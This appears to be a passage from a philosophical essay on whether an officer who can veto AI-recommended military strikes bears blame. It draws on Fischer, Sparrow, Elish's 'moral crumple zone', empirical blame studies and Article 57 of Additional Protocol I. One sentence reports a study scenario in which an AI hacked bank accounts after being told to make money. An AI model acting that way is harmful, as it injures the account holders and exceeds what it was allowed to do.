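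Cases of failing to act seem different. Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, discusses an example he developed with Mark Ravizza. John sees a child struggling in the sea, thinks he could easily save the child, and walks on because he can't be bothered. Unknown to him, sharks between the beach and the child would have eaten him if he had jumped in. Fischer holds that John is responsible for deciding not to help and for not trying, but not for failing to save the child. In an earlier paper, *Responsibility and Failure*, he concluded that people can be responsible for actions they could not have avoided, but not for failing to do what they could not have done.

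Fischer later gave up that asymmetry because of cases like this one from Alison McIntyre. A forest ranger decides not to fight a fire by starting a smaller one in its path. In one version, his fuel tank is empty and his matches are wet, so he would have failed, and he doesn't seem responsible for the loss of the forest. In the other, his equipment works, but if he had seriously considered using it, a neurologist hired by fanatics would have made him decide against it. This ranger does seem responsible, although he could not have stopped the fire either.

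Fischer explains the difference by distinguishing two kinds of control. A driver who steers her car to the right has what he calls guidance control. If she could also have steered it left, she has regulative control. Suppose the steering is broken, so the car would have gone right whatever she did. If she happens to turn right, she still guides the car, although she had no alternative. Fischer argues that responsibility requires only guidance control.

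A veto is a form of regulative control, a power to make things go differently. If Fischer is right, the officer's responsibility depends on how she actually came to approve the strike, not on her having that power. Her approval must come from a process that is her own and responds to reasons, meaning roughly that she would recognise a sensible range of reasons to refuse and would act on at least some of them. An officer who weighs the evidence badly meets this standard. One who has been approving strikes by reflex for an hour may not, because nothing on the screen would have stopped her. Oddly, this may leave the reflexive officer less directly to blame for the approval than a colleague who thought about it. Any blame she deserves would have to come from letting her work become a reflex.

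Fischer adds a second requirement for cases where a person fails to prevent something. The outcome must have depended on what she did, setting aside any intervention that would have happened only if she had acted differently. Suppose the officer is on the loop and does not abort. If the abort link was already dead, pressing the key would not have saved the clinic, so she is responsible for not trying but not for the deaths. If the link worked but her commander would have ordered a second strike if she had aborted, Fischer sets that order aside because it was never given, and the officer is responsible for failing to save the clinic.

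This is hard to accept, since she was equally unable to save the patients in both cases. In *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions*, Philip Swenson similarly argues that if the sharks excuse John, they should also excuse him when they are in a pen that someone would have opened. If they do, then an irresistible desire that would have stopped him from helping should excuse him as well. Cova (2017) replies that Frankfurt's original case is still different, because Jones performs the action and his behaviour explains why it happened. A man who fails to do the impossible has not, strictly speaking, omitted anything, and his behaviour does not explain why the thing was not done.

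Cova's distinction separates the two kinds of veto better than Fischer's does. When an officer in the loop approves a strike, her approval helps explain why it happened, even if a colleague would otherwise have approved it. If an officer on the loop had an abort key that could not have saved anyone, her failure to use it does not help explain the deaths. She may still deserve severe blame for not trying. If she thought the key worked and left it alone out of indifference, she showed the same disregard for the patients whether or not it actually worked.

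### Approving and failing to abort

An officer who could have aborted a strike but did not might deserve less blame than if she had approved it. Many people think that killing is worse than letting someone die, and approving a strike looks more like killing than failing to abort one does.

Failing to veto a wrongful attack differs from letting a drowning child die as a passer-by. The passer-by did not put the child in the water and had no special duty towards it, whereas the officer's own side launched the attack and her job was to stop it if it was wrong. The difference between approving an attack and not aborting it can also depend on a software setting. If omissions deserved less blame just because they are omissions, an army could make its reviewers less blameworthy for the same deaths by changing the default from waiting for approval to attacking unless someone aborts.

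Whoever changed the default takes on more of the blame, because the strike now goes ahead without anyone having to judge it. But this doesn't reduce the fault of an officer who saw the ambulances, had time to abort, and chose not to. She made much the same choice as an officer who saw them and pressed "approve".

The default does affect what an observer can infer. An approval shows that the officer acted on this strike, though possibly without thinking. A missing abort might mean that she judged the strike lawful, that she was still deciding, or that she never saw it. Fischer suggests tracing an omission to the cause of what the person did instead. The officer was using her time reasonably if she was examining a doubtful strike on a school while the clinic's ninety seconds ran out, but not if she was reading messages on her phone. Officers on the loop will often deserve less blame than those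 who approve, but only because they more often lack time or knowledge.

### Blame for earlier choices

Sometimes a person is to blame for an action because of something she did earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Philosophers call this tracing. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) applies it to people who work with automated systems, such as a pilot whose aircraft has a collision-avoidance system that can take over in an emergency. The pilot has a duty to check in advance, or have others check, whether the system will let him do what he ought to do. If he neglects this and later cannot avoid a collision, his responsibility traces back to the neglected check.

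The officer made several earlier choices that might affect whether she is to blame. If she skipped a training session on reading the dates of records, knew what it covered, and had no good reason to miss it, she is in much the same position as the drunk driver. If she instead skipped a session that covered only how to log in, she was at fault for missing it, but that fault does not explain the deaths at the clinic.

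Accepting the post is a weaker basis for blame. The officer may have had no say in it, or no way of knowing that she would have ninety seconds for each strike. People are generally to blame for what follows from an earlier choice only if they could have roughly foreseen it. An officer who had already worked at the headquarters could have, but a newcomer probably could not. Even the experienced officer might reasonably have accepted the post to keep it from going to someone more careless.

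Tolerating the pace is different because after one shift she knows how little she can check, and each later shift gives her another chance to report it, ask for help or slow down. If she says nothing for six months because the arrangement is comfortable, the ninety-second limit no longer excuses her completely. If she has complained in writing every week and the commander has ignored her, he is mainly responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the same point about the pilot, who has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If he doesn't meet the conditions for responsibility, through no fault of his own, responsibility may trace back to them or to the designers.

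### Is there a responsibility gap?

Tracing can also fail to identify anyone in particular to blame. The clerk who failed to update the record had a backlog, the programmer assumed that records would be current, and the officer could not check. *Responsibility Gaps* defines such a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that can be assigned to people under leading theories and the larger amount that, according to strong intuitions, someone should bear.

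Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that machines that learn create a gap in responsibility. Traditionally, people held the manufacturer or operator responsible for what a machine did. If the machine keeps changing its behaviour as it learns, neither can predict what it will do, even in principle, so holding them responsible would be unjust. He thought society would have to either face this gap or give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic.

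Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), applied the problem to weapons and drew a stricter conclusion. He argued that if an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity, its programmers could not have foreseen what it would do, its commander did not choose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow held that fighting justly requires someone to be responsible for deaths in war, so armies should not use weapons if nobody could fairly be held responsible for the killings.

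On Sparrow's argument, a veto closes the responsibility gap only if it would be fair to blame the person who holds it. If the officer has no means of judging the recommendations, naming her as the responsible person makes her a scapegoat and leaves the gap open. The clinic is a poor example of what worried Matthias, because people can know that old records contain errors without predicting how a machine will learn. There might be a true gap if the software had flagged the clinic because of a pattern in the data that no person could have recognised or expected.

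Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that good design can prevent the gap. They developed Fischer and Ravizza's account of control into a theory of meaningful human control, the demand that people, not machines, remain in control of decisions about lethal force. The theory sets two conditions. Under the "tracking" condition, the whole arrangement of people and machines must respond to the relevant facts and to people's moral reasons. If children were at the target, for example, the method in use would lead its user to believe so, and the attack would change accordingly. Under the "tracing" condition, the outcome must always be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system.

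They illustrate a failure of tracking with software that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It gave good results, but would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The headquarters in the clinic case has a similar defect. The officer's screen would have looked the same whether the building was a command post or a clinic, because the software was responding to an entry in a file. Her veto therefore did not put the strike under meaningful human control. The theory does not always require a person at the last step, since a system could satisfy tracking by responding to the reasons of designers or policy-makers.

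The theory is better at preventing responsibility gaps than at dealing with one that already exists. If the headquarters failed the tracking condition, the families still want to know who is to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can point to the people who had a duty to make sure the officer could do her job. But each of those people may have had an excuse, and the regress about culpable ignorance then starts again further up the chain.

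Other philosophers deny that such gaps are a special problem. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that the important question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly. Engineers build bridges to withstand floods up to a certain size, and if a far larger flood destroys one, the deaths may be nobody's fault. Similarly, a weapon might meet a demanding standard of reliability and still kill some civilians. If the standard was fair to those civilians, perhaps nobody is to blame, and that need not make the weapon wrong to use. Anyone who set the standard too low would be to blame.

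If Simpson and Müller are right, an officer who follows a sound procedure need not conclude that she or someone else is to blame for every mistaken death. This conclusion is humane, but an army could abuse it by calling any mistake acceptable. It would not excuse the attack on the clinic if the army knew its records were out of date and could easily have corrected them, since only the failure to correct them would have put the patients at risk.

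Johannes Himmelreich's *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) challenges the claim that a commander lacks control over what an autonomous weapon does. A commander may not choose each target, but whether the weapon causes harm still depends on his decision to deploy it. He may therefore be responsible even though the officer gave the last approval, and his share doesn't automatically reduce hers. Sparrow could object that control over deployment is too general to justify blaming the commander for one unforeseeable killing. This objection has some force if the commander had every reason to trust the weapon, but little if he set a pace that made checking impossible.

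Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that holding someone responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. People can demand explanations, insist on changes and correct the machine itself, even when nobody meets the conditions for full blame. An officer who was not at fault could still owe the families an account of what she saw and did. That account would have value, but even alongside changes to the system, it might not satisfy families who believe that somebody deserves punishment.

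This disagreement arises partly because there is more than one kind of responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which concerns whether people understand and carry out their duty to prevent harm. Sparrow is mainly concerned with culpability, while much of what Tigard describes would meet the need for accountability. In the clinic case, the gap in active responsibility came first. If someone had clearly had the job of removing old entries, and the time to do it, the question of blame might never have arisen.

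### Justified vetoes and the duty to refuse

Suppose now that the officer rejects the strike because the record is nine years old, but the building is a real command post, and the next day the enemy uses it to direct an attack that kills several soldiers. Zimmerman and Haji hold that blame depends on whether a person believed she was doing wrong, so they would not blame her if she sincerely thought the veto was right. Philosophers who ask whether her belief was reasonable would not blame her either if she had no quick way to find out more. But a person can also be to blame for a veto if she made it in culpable ignorance. If she could have opened a recent image showing military vehicles in the courtyard with one click, and she rejected the strike to save herself the effort of looking, the soldiers' families have good reason to blame her.

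An officer who justifiably vetoes a strike deserves some praise, but usually not much, since stopping wrongful strikes is her job. She deserves more if the error was hard to spot or if she had to sacrifice something to reject the strike. It matters less whether she could have brought herself to approve it. Fischer describes Matthew, who rescues a drowning child without hesitation. If he had considered walking on, irresistible guilt would have made him save the child anyway. Matthew still deserves praise, and so does an officer whose conscience would never have let her bomb a clinic.

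Philosophers disagree about how to judge a person who does the right thing while thinking it is wrong. The usual example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes he is stealing from Jim's owner. Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise because he is responding to Jim's humanity, even if he can't put it into words. Paulina Sliwa thinks he doesn't, because he doesn't know he is acting rightly. Zimmerman would even blame him for defying his own conscience. An officer might likewise veto a strike because the people in the image trouble her, while believing she is letting her unit down. Arpaly's view seems the most plausible here, because the officer acted out of concern for those people.

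A person can have this kind of moral knowledge without being certain of the facts. Petrov thought the missile warning was about as likely to be real as false, but he could still have known that he should not confirm an attack on that evidence when so much was at stake, so Sliwa's requirement need not rule out giving him credit.

The officer can have a duty to refuse even if she would suffer for it. Most people accept that someone must rescue a stranger if the risk is small, but need not die to do so. The officer differs from a rescuer because she would be helping to kill the people in the clinic. If she has good evidence that the building is a clinic, the prospect of a reprimand or the end of her career does not justify approving the strike. A credible threat of execution might excuse her if it was the reason she gave in, but approving the strike would still be wrong. Danger to her fellow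 soldiers is different from harm to herself, and may be a legitimate reason in favour of the strike.

The duty is less clear when refusal seems futile. If the officer believes that a colleague will approve the strike as soon as she rejects it, refusing may seem to risk her career without saving the patients. She still has a reason not to take part in killing them, and she may be wrong about her colleague. If she records that the building's file is nine years old, she will also give the next reviewer a reason for doubt, which the original recommendation did not do.

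## Does the person with the veto become a scapegoat?

People may blame the reviewing officer for the strike on the clinic whether or not she deserves it. Her approval is on record and much easier to find than the clerk's neglected file or the programmer's mistaken assumption. Experiments suggest that observers readily blame a human supervisor, even one who could do little. Armed forces have been less ready to punish such supervisors. The US Navy punished nobody over the Vincennes, and the British inquiry into the Tornado recorded no punishment of the Patriot crew.

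### The moral crumple zone

A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, took the term from the parts of a car that absorb the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without those readings, so it handed control to the pilots, and the protections that normally prevent a stall shut off. One pilot pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. Another pushed it down, but neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The nose eventually rose so far that the computer rejected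 the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned, so the correct response set off the alarm. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

French investigators blamed several causes, including the crew's responses, their training and the feedback the system gave them. American news outlets focused on the pilots. Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish notes that a typical CNN report did not mention this until its second half.

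Elish argues that the rules for certifying autopilots made this result likely. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. By that standard, the autopilot on Flight 447 worked correctly, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could have failed. This is why she considers a moral crumple zone to be more than an ordinary scapegoat. The same thing could happen at the officer's headquarters. If the army's acceptance test checks only that the software displays a recommendation and waits for approval, the software would pass even if it recommended bombing a clinic.

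Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. A technician's rapid entry of wrong commands triggered the fault, but patients sued the manufacturer and the *New York Times* reported a computer mistake. Elish suggests this was because investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard of the accidents, and because the technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned. An officer in a similar position would presumably be safer from unfair blame if, before anyone spoke to the press, an inquiry preserved a record of what her screen had shown.

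Elish claims that the pilots received blame out of proportion to their control, but not that they did nothing wrong. They were still above 30,000 feet when recovery was fairly simple, at least in theory. Her evidence is a few famous accidents and the headlines about them, which show that disproportionate blame can happen but not how often it does.

The scapegoat idea fits some military cases better than others. Petrov believed that honouring him for dismissing the false missile warning would have meant blaming the people who built the system. If he was right, his superiors denied him recognition to protect the technology. The captain of the Vincennes, by contrast, later received a medal. At Minab, the public has had no particular reviewer to blame, because no published account names one.

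### Does the institution put her there to take the blame?

A more serious charge is that institutions keep a person in the loop to pass responsibility down to her. Douer and Meyer observe that designers often keep people there to handle unexpected events, even when those people may be unable to do so. The law may then hold a person fully responsible although she contributed very little to the outcome. Douer and Meyer also describe a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which someone has a duty but not the authority to fulfil it. The officer would be in this position if she had to answer for every strike but needed a colonel's permission to reject a strike.

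Elish gives examples of rules that leave responsibility with people while machines take over more of the work. For decades, American aviation regulations have made the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, although software now does much of the flying. In 2015, Tesla proposed that drivers click the turn signal to approve each lane change the car made by itself. Elon Musk said that year that drivers could almost take their hands off the wheel but could not abdicate responsibility.

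The safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash was closer to the officer's position on the loop. A self-driving test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, but was looking down shortly before the impact. According to Elish, the software had misidentified the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking, which would probably have stopped it in time. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

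None of this proves that Uber hired a driver to take the blame. The car needed somebody to watch it, and an attentive driver might have saved the pedestrian. Motive is easier to judge from what an institution does once it knows that the job is impossible. If the officer's commander learns that reviewers can't check forty recommendations an hour, but keeps the same pace and staffing and still has a reviewer sign for every strike, it becomes much more plausible that the reviewers are there to take the blame.

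An institution can benefit from this arrangement without intending to. In *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants judged who was responsible when an automated system did something wrong. They considered the supervisor more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, when the system was supervised than when it was fully autonomous, and they considered every other party that the law might hold liable less responsible. A company or army that adds a supervisor might therefore expect the public to blame everyone else less. That may sometimes be fair, since real supervision adds control, but it is unfair if the supervisor can't intervene in time.

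### How observers divide the blame

Observers seem to make too little allowance for a person's inability to intervene. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that people blame drivers for crashes that the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. Participants read about a collision and rated the responsibility of the driver, the automated car and its manufacturer from 0 to 100. They also rated how aware the driver would have been and whether she could have taken control successfully. If people judge officers in the same way, they could blame an officer whose veto came too late to save anyone.

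In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) analysed answers from 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany about a military case based on Robert Sparrow's argument about killer robots. Participants read that a general had sent an aircraft to attack a factory, but its pilot instead bombed a column of surrendering soldiers. The pilot was an experienced human for some participants and an autonomous AI system for others. Participants rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and the general on a seven-point scale.

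Participants rated the AI less responsible than the human pilot, but still above the midpoint of the scale on average. Sparrow had expected people to resist holding a machine morally responsible. Participants held the general more responsible when he sent the AI than when he sent the human, by between 0.58 and 0.73 standard deviations depending on the country, but they blamed him less for sending the AI than they blamed the human pilot for dropping the bomb. The average rating for the general and the pilot together did not differ significantly between the AI and human versions.

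People seem to want to blame somebody, and a human subordinate takes some of the blame that would otherwise fall on the commander. Kneer and Christen warn that someone could exploit these tendencies to shift blame deliberately. But in the scenario they tested, the human pilot knowingly committed a war crime, so people were right to blame him heavily. The study doesn't show how people would judge a reviewer who approved an AI's mistake.

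People sometimes blame a machine more than the person who gave it a task. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found that observers judged an AI that hacked bank accounts more severely than the user who had told it to make money. Some studies of car crashes find that people hold an automated vehicle less responsible than a human driver for an equally serious crash, while others find that people judge the automated crash more harshly. A person with a veto therefore can't predict whether people will mainly blame her or the machine.

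*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an experiment about a drone strike that would prevent a terrorist attack but might kill a child. Participants blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either decision. If this pattern holds more widely, an officer who expects to be judged this way has a selfish reason to approve a doubtful strike. However, the experiment involved a choice between two known dangers, whereas someone who rejects a strike on a clinic may prevent a massacre without giving the enemy any advantage.

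### How responsible people feel

A person in the role may also blame herself too much, or feel less responsible than she is. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how the number of available choices affects people's sense of responsibility. They asked 274 participants to oversee a simulated civilian delivery drone through ten short flights, each of which ran into trouble such as bad weather. The video then stopped, and participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. Everyone saw six actions, but an AI had left six, four, two or one of them selectable, depending on the group.

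On the last flight, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone." Those with only one selectable action felt less responsible than the other groups. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash and had known less. Two actions were enough to raise the feeling of responsibility, since the groups with two, four and six did not differ significantly. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not vary with the number of actions, while ratings of the AI's responsibility differed only between the groups with one and six.

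Even participants with only one action could refuse it, as an officer in the loop can, but rejections were rare in every group. Faas and colleagues give the total as both 44 and 50 out of 2,800 decisions, which is less than 2 per cent either way. They suggest this was because rejecting everything could not save the drone. The officer's veto is different because refusing the strike would save the clinic. Her position would be closer to that of the group with one action if she believed a colleague would approve whatever she rejected.

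The last flight also suggests that a choice can make people feel responsible without giving them any control over the outcome. Participants with two or more actions could not have saved that drone either, though they did not know it. But they had also made more mistakes than the one-action group on earlier flights, and those crashes may have affected their answers. Faas and colleagues warn designers against offering "pseudo-choices" to make people feel responsible. A headquarters could do much the same by letting the officer choose among three munitions for a strike she has no means of assessing.

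Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, asked 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to act as drone operators. An attack was clearly justified in some scenarios and clearly wrong in others. In the hardest ones, attacking would kill enemies but endanger civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could harm allied troops. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, and sometimes received an AI's advice after reading the details. They then rated how responsible they felt for each decision, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (fully).

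The average responsibility rating was 75 without AI and 69 with it. Cutting the time from 15 seconds to 4 had a smaller effect, lowering the rating from 73 to 71, and the loss was greater in the morally difficult scenarios. Salatino and colleagues see an ethical danger in this. They may be right, but participants still felt largely responsible after a fall of six points on a 200-point scale. The researchers also do not report that AI advice or time pressure changed how often participants attacked. Participants attacked in 96 per cent of the clearly justified cases, 60 per cent of the difficult ones and 2 per cent of the clearly wrong ones.

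*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint on a similar task with military cadets and officers, adds a test in which some of the AI's advice was obviously wrong. Participants were more likely to make wrong or morally questionable choices when the AI recommended them, and time pressure did not increase this effect. They again felt less responsible when using AI, especially when hurried, but seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when its advice was wrong. If so, reviewers who have not noticed a mistake are the most likely to feel detached, although they have the most need to look again.

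People who feel less responsible are sometimes right. In Douer and Meyer's laboratory experiments, people's ratings of their own responsibility correlated strongly with the share that the entropy measure predicted for them, so they apparently had some sense of how much they contributed. But a small average contribution does not excuse an officer who sees ambulances outside a building and still approves the strike, and the comforting feeling that the system decided could make it easier for her to approve it.

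### Moral injury

Some operators may feel too much responsibility and suffer moral injury, which is lasting distress at having done, or failed to prevent, something that violates one's own moral beliefs. This can happen even if nobody else blames them, and even if they were not at fault.

Evidence on remote warfare is limited. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a review of research on drone operators, argues that their distress differs from traditional combat trauma and centres on moral injury. It proposes that operators become closely integrated with their equipment because they see the battlefield through cameras and act on it through remote controls. This is a theory about why killing from a distance can still hurt the person who does it, and it gives no rate of moral injury among people who review AI recommendations.

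*Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues* collects experts' concerns about AI and the enhancement of soldiers' abilities. Some feared that people whom AI directs in military operations would become passive and alienated, and they linked alienation to post-traumatic stress. Their concern is reasonable, but it is a prediction. The officer with the veto might suffer less than a drone pilot because she reviews a file instead of watching the street, or more because she later learns from the news what the file left out. Nobody seems to have measured which is more common.

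### Who may blame the officer?

Even if the officer was careless, someone may lack the moral standing to blame her, meaning that they are not entitled to hold the wrong against her. The philosopher G. A. Cohen described two ways to challenge a critic's standing without disputing the criticism. The person blamed can accuse the critic of hypocrisy, for having done the same kind of thing, or of complicity, for having helped to bring the wrong about.

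Whether the commander who set the ninety-second pace is complicit depends on how the pace affected the officer. If she could have read the date in ten seconds but was looking at her phone, his order had little to do with her failure, and he can fairly say so. If finding the date would have taken a twenty-minute phone call, his order ruled that out, so his complaint against her is false and his standing to blame her hardly matters. His standing matters most in cases between these two, for example if she could have checked this record but had stopped opening records by the seventh hour of her shift, partly because of the pace he set.

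The commander could be complicit without being a hypocrite. R. Jay Wallace argues that hypocrites wrong the people they blame by claiming a protection from criticism that they deny to others. The commander does this if he wants the inquiry to examine her ninety seconds but not his order. He avoids it by telling the inquiry that he set a dangerous pace and that she also failed to look. He is still complicit, but he probably regains some of his standing to blame her.

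A commander also has duties that do not depend on his standing to blame a subordinate. He may need to take her off the post that evening to protect whoever is on the next list, and the law can require commanders to punish subordinates' crimes. So he may be obliged to start proceedings against someone he is badly placed to reproach. His sensible course is to report the strike and let someone who had no part in setting the pace judge them both.

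The families of the people killed in the clinic are in a much stronger position. They suffered the wrong and did nothing to cause it. They don't need to understand targeting procedures to demand an explanation, although they could be mistaken about who was at fault. If the officer had no way to check the record, it would be a mistake to blame her, but they could still ask her what she saw. A relative who had cheered attacks on the other side's hospitals could be accused of hypocrisy if he condemned her for bombing the clinic. That would weaken his moral criticism, but he would still be entitled to know why his daughter died.

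Losing the standing to blame someone does not make that person innocent. Even if the commander is a hypocrite, the officer was no more careful because of it. The families could make the same accusation with full standing, and she could make it against herself. Some philosophers, including Macalester Bell, doubt that standing should matter so much, since a hypocrite's criticism may be accurate and may lead the person criticised to do better. The officer can still tell the commander that he set the pace, and an inquiry should take that seriously because it may reveal a second person at fault, but she would still have to explain why she didn't open the record.

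## What does the law of war require of the person with the veto?

The law of war sometimes requires the reviewing officer to use her veto, and a court can hold her to that duty no matter who reports her. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and applies to wars between states. Article 57 sets out the precautions an attacker must take to spare civilians. An army that takes these precautions can still bomb a clinic by mistake without breaking the law. An officer who fails to take them has broken the law but may not have committed a crime, because criminal liability depends largely on what she knew and intended.

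### The duties in Article 57

The article begins with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians during military operations. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, argues that this duty has legal force of its own and covers preparations for combat as well as attacks. Maintaining a target database is arguably such a preparation, so an army might breach the duty by neglecting its records long before anyone proposes a strike. The care required also increases with the danger to civilians, according to *Principle of precautions*, a reference page from the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre.

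People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its target is military and has no special protection, such as that given to hospitals. They don't have to be certain, but Quéguiner writes that mere suspicion is not enough and that anyone in doubt must get more information before attacking. If time has passed since the planning, they must also check whether the target has changed. Nobody did this for the clinic.

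The same people must choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it. In the Second World War, Allied aircrews bombed factories in occupied countries at times when the workers were away. States need not buy the most precise weapons, but in Quéguiner's view they must use any they already have where practicable. If the officer thinks a target is lawful but the proposed bomb is too large, she should therefore send the strike back, even if her software offers only "approve" and "reject".

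They must also refrain from an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. This rule of proportionality concerns incidental harm from an attack on a lawful target. If the building is only a clinic, destroying it brings no military advantage, and a low casualty estimate can't make the strike lawful.

Finally, forces must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Quéguiner considers this a personal duty of every member of the armed forces who learns something the planners did not know. If an aircrew sent to bomb a command centre sees a red cross on the roof, they must hold off, report it and ask for confirmation. They may not attack unless further information shows that the building is military. The duty can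 continue after launch. In 1999 a NATO pilot noticed a church near the radar site he had fired at, and steered the weapon into the woods.

This last duty obliges the officer to use her veto once she realises that the building is a clinic. She must reject the strike if she is in the loop and abort it if she is on the loop. She would breach the rule by letting the ninety seconds run out, just as she would by pressing "approve".

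### Who has each duty

The duties to verify targets, limit harm to civilians and refrain from attacks expected to harm them excessively bind "those who plan or decide upon an attack". An officer in the loop fits that description if her approval is the decision to strike. Some states wanted to limit these duties to higher ranks. Switzerland accepted them only for commanders at battalion level and above, until it withdrew its reservation in 2005. A paper published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) rejects such limits and holds that the duties fall on people with the authority and practical ability to take precautions. On that view, even a junior analyst must verify a target if she can check and reject it.

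It is less clear who decides on an attack when the officer is on the loop. The strike goes ahead unless she stops it, so the decision seems to belong to whoever set the system to launch by default. That commander would then have the main duty to verify, while the officer would still have to abort if a mistake became apparent. No mistake will become apparent to her if she isn't watching, so an army could weaken her duty by making launch the default, unless her post or the duty of constant care also requires her to watch. At least one of them probably does, since supervision would otherwise have no purpose.

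Other people are responsible for their own part. Quéguiner writes that the intelligence services are responsible for unreliable information, while planners and commanders are responsible if, given reliable information, they make the wrong decision through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. In the clinic case, whoever kept the old record would also be responsible.

### What is feasible, and for whom?

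"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, but states have disagreed about which circumstances count. Britain's statement when it signed the Protocol included those relevant to the success of military operations. This seemed to let military interests override humanitarian ones, and Britain added humanitarian considerations when it ratified the Protocol.

An officer may have only ninety seconds if a missile is approaching, but the building in the clinic case had been on file for years. Quéguiner accepts faster procedures for targets that appear suddenly, provided they leave room for practical precautions. Such haste is much harder to justify for a fixed building, and the commander who chose the pace can't use it to argue that a longer check was impossible. The officer didn't choose the pace, so she may have done everything feasible for her even though the headquarters did not.

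Courts and military lawyers generally ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg applied an early version of this test to Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had devastated northern Norway because he wrongly expected Soviet troops to pursue him. The tribunal acquitted him on that charge because he could honestly have thought the destruction necessary. Later judges have looked for more than an honest belief. In 2003, in the case of the Bosnian Serb commander Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in his position, making reasonable use of the information available, would have expected.

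The standard protects the officer from hindsight, but it doesn't excuse her for ignoring a record she could have opened with one click. It is harder to apply when the armed forces have information she can't access, such as the analyst's 2019 observation about the school at Minab. A reviewer could reasonably not have known about it, even though the armed forces as a whole had the means to know.

### States outside the Protocol

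The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the Protocol, but they are still bound by customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them obligatory. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guidance on the law of war, traces the duty to take precautions to Rule 15 of the Red Cross study of customary law. The study's next rules restate most of Article 57, including the duty to cancel or suspend an attack.

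Israel's Supreme Court ruled in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings that the army needs thoroughly verified information before it attacks a civilian for taking part in hostilities. In 2023, the US Department of Defense revised its Law of War Manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Earlier editions had said that customary international law contained no such presumption.

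The American presumption is broader than the Protocol's in one respect. Under Article 52 of the Protocol, an attacker in doubt must presume that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or school, is not being used to help the enemy's military effort. An outdated record could lead the officer to think that the clinic was not that kind of building. But either presumption helps only if she notices that the evidence is weak.

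### Can an AI recommendation justify a strike?

No rule prevents a commander from relying on software. Quéguiner accepts that planners mostly depend on indirect information from satellites, reconnaissance and other sources, and that nobody expects them to know each target personally. A recommendation from a well-tested system could be better evidence than a hurried report from a frightened informant.

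But its value depends on what the system has assessed. Suppose the software gives the building a confidence level of 98 per cent. That may refer to the match between the building in the image and the one in the file. The match is correct, but the figure does not measure whether the file is still correct. The officer can reasonably rely on the software to find the right building and still have no good reason to believe that the building is a command post.

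Test results have a similar limitation. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, points out that an accuracy rate comes from a particular sample and may not hold in new circumstances, which are common in war. She also warns that systems need enough examples of things that are not targets. A system trained mainly on examples of command posts could perform well in tests and still mistake a busy clinic for one. A reasonable commander would want to know how well the system performed on this kind of building in this kind of city, and how recently it was tested.

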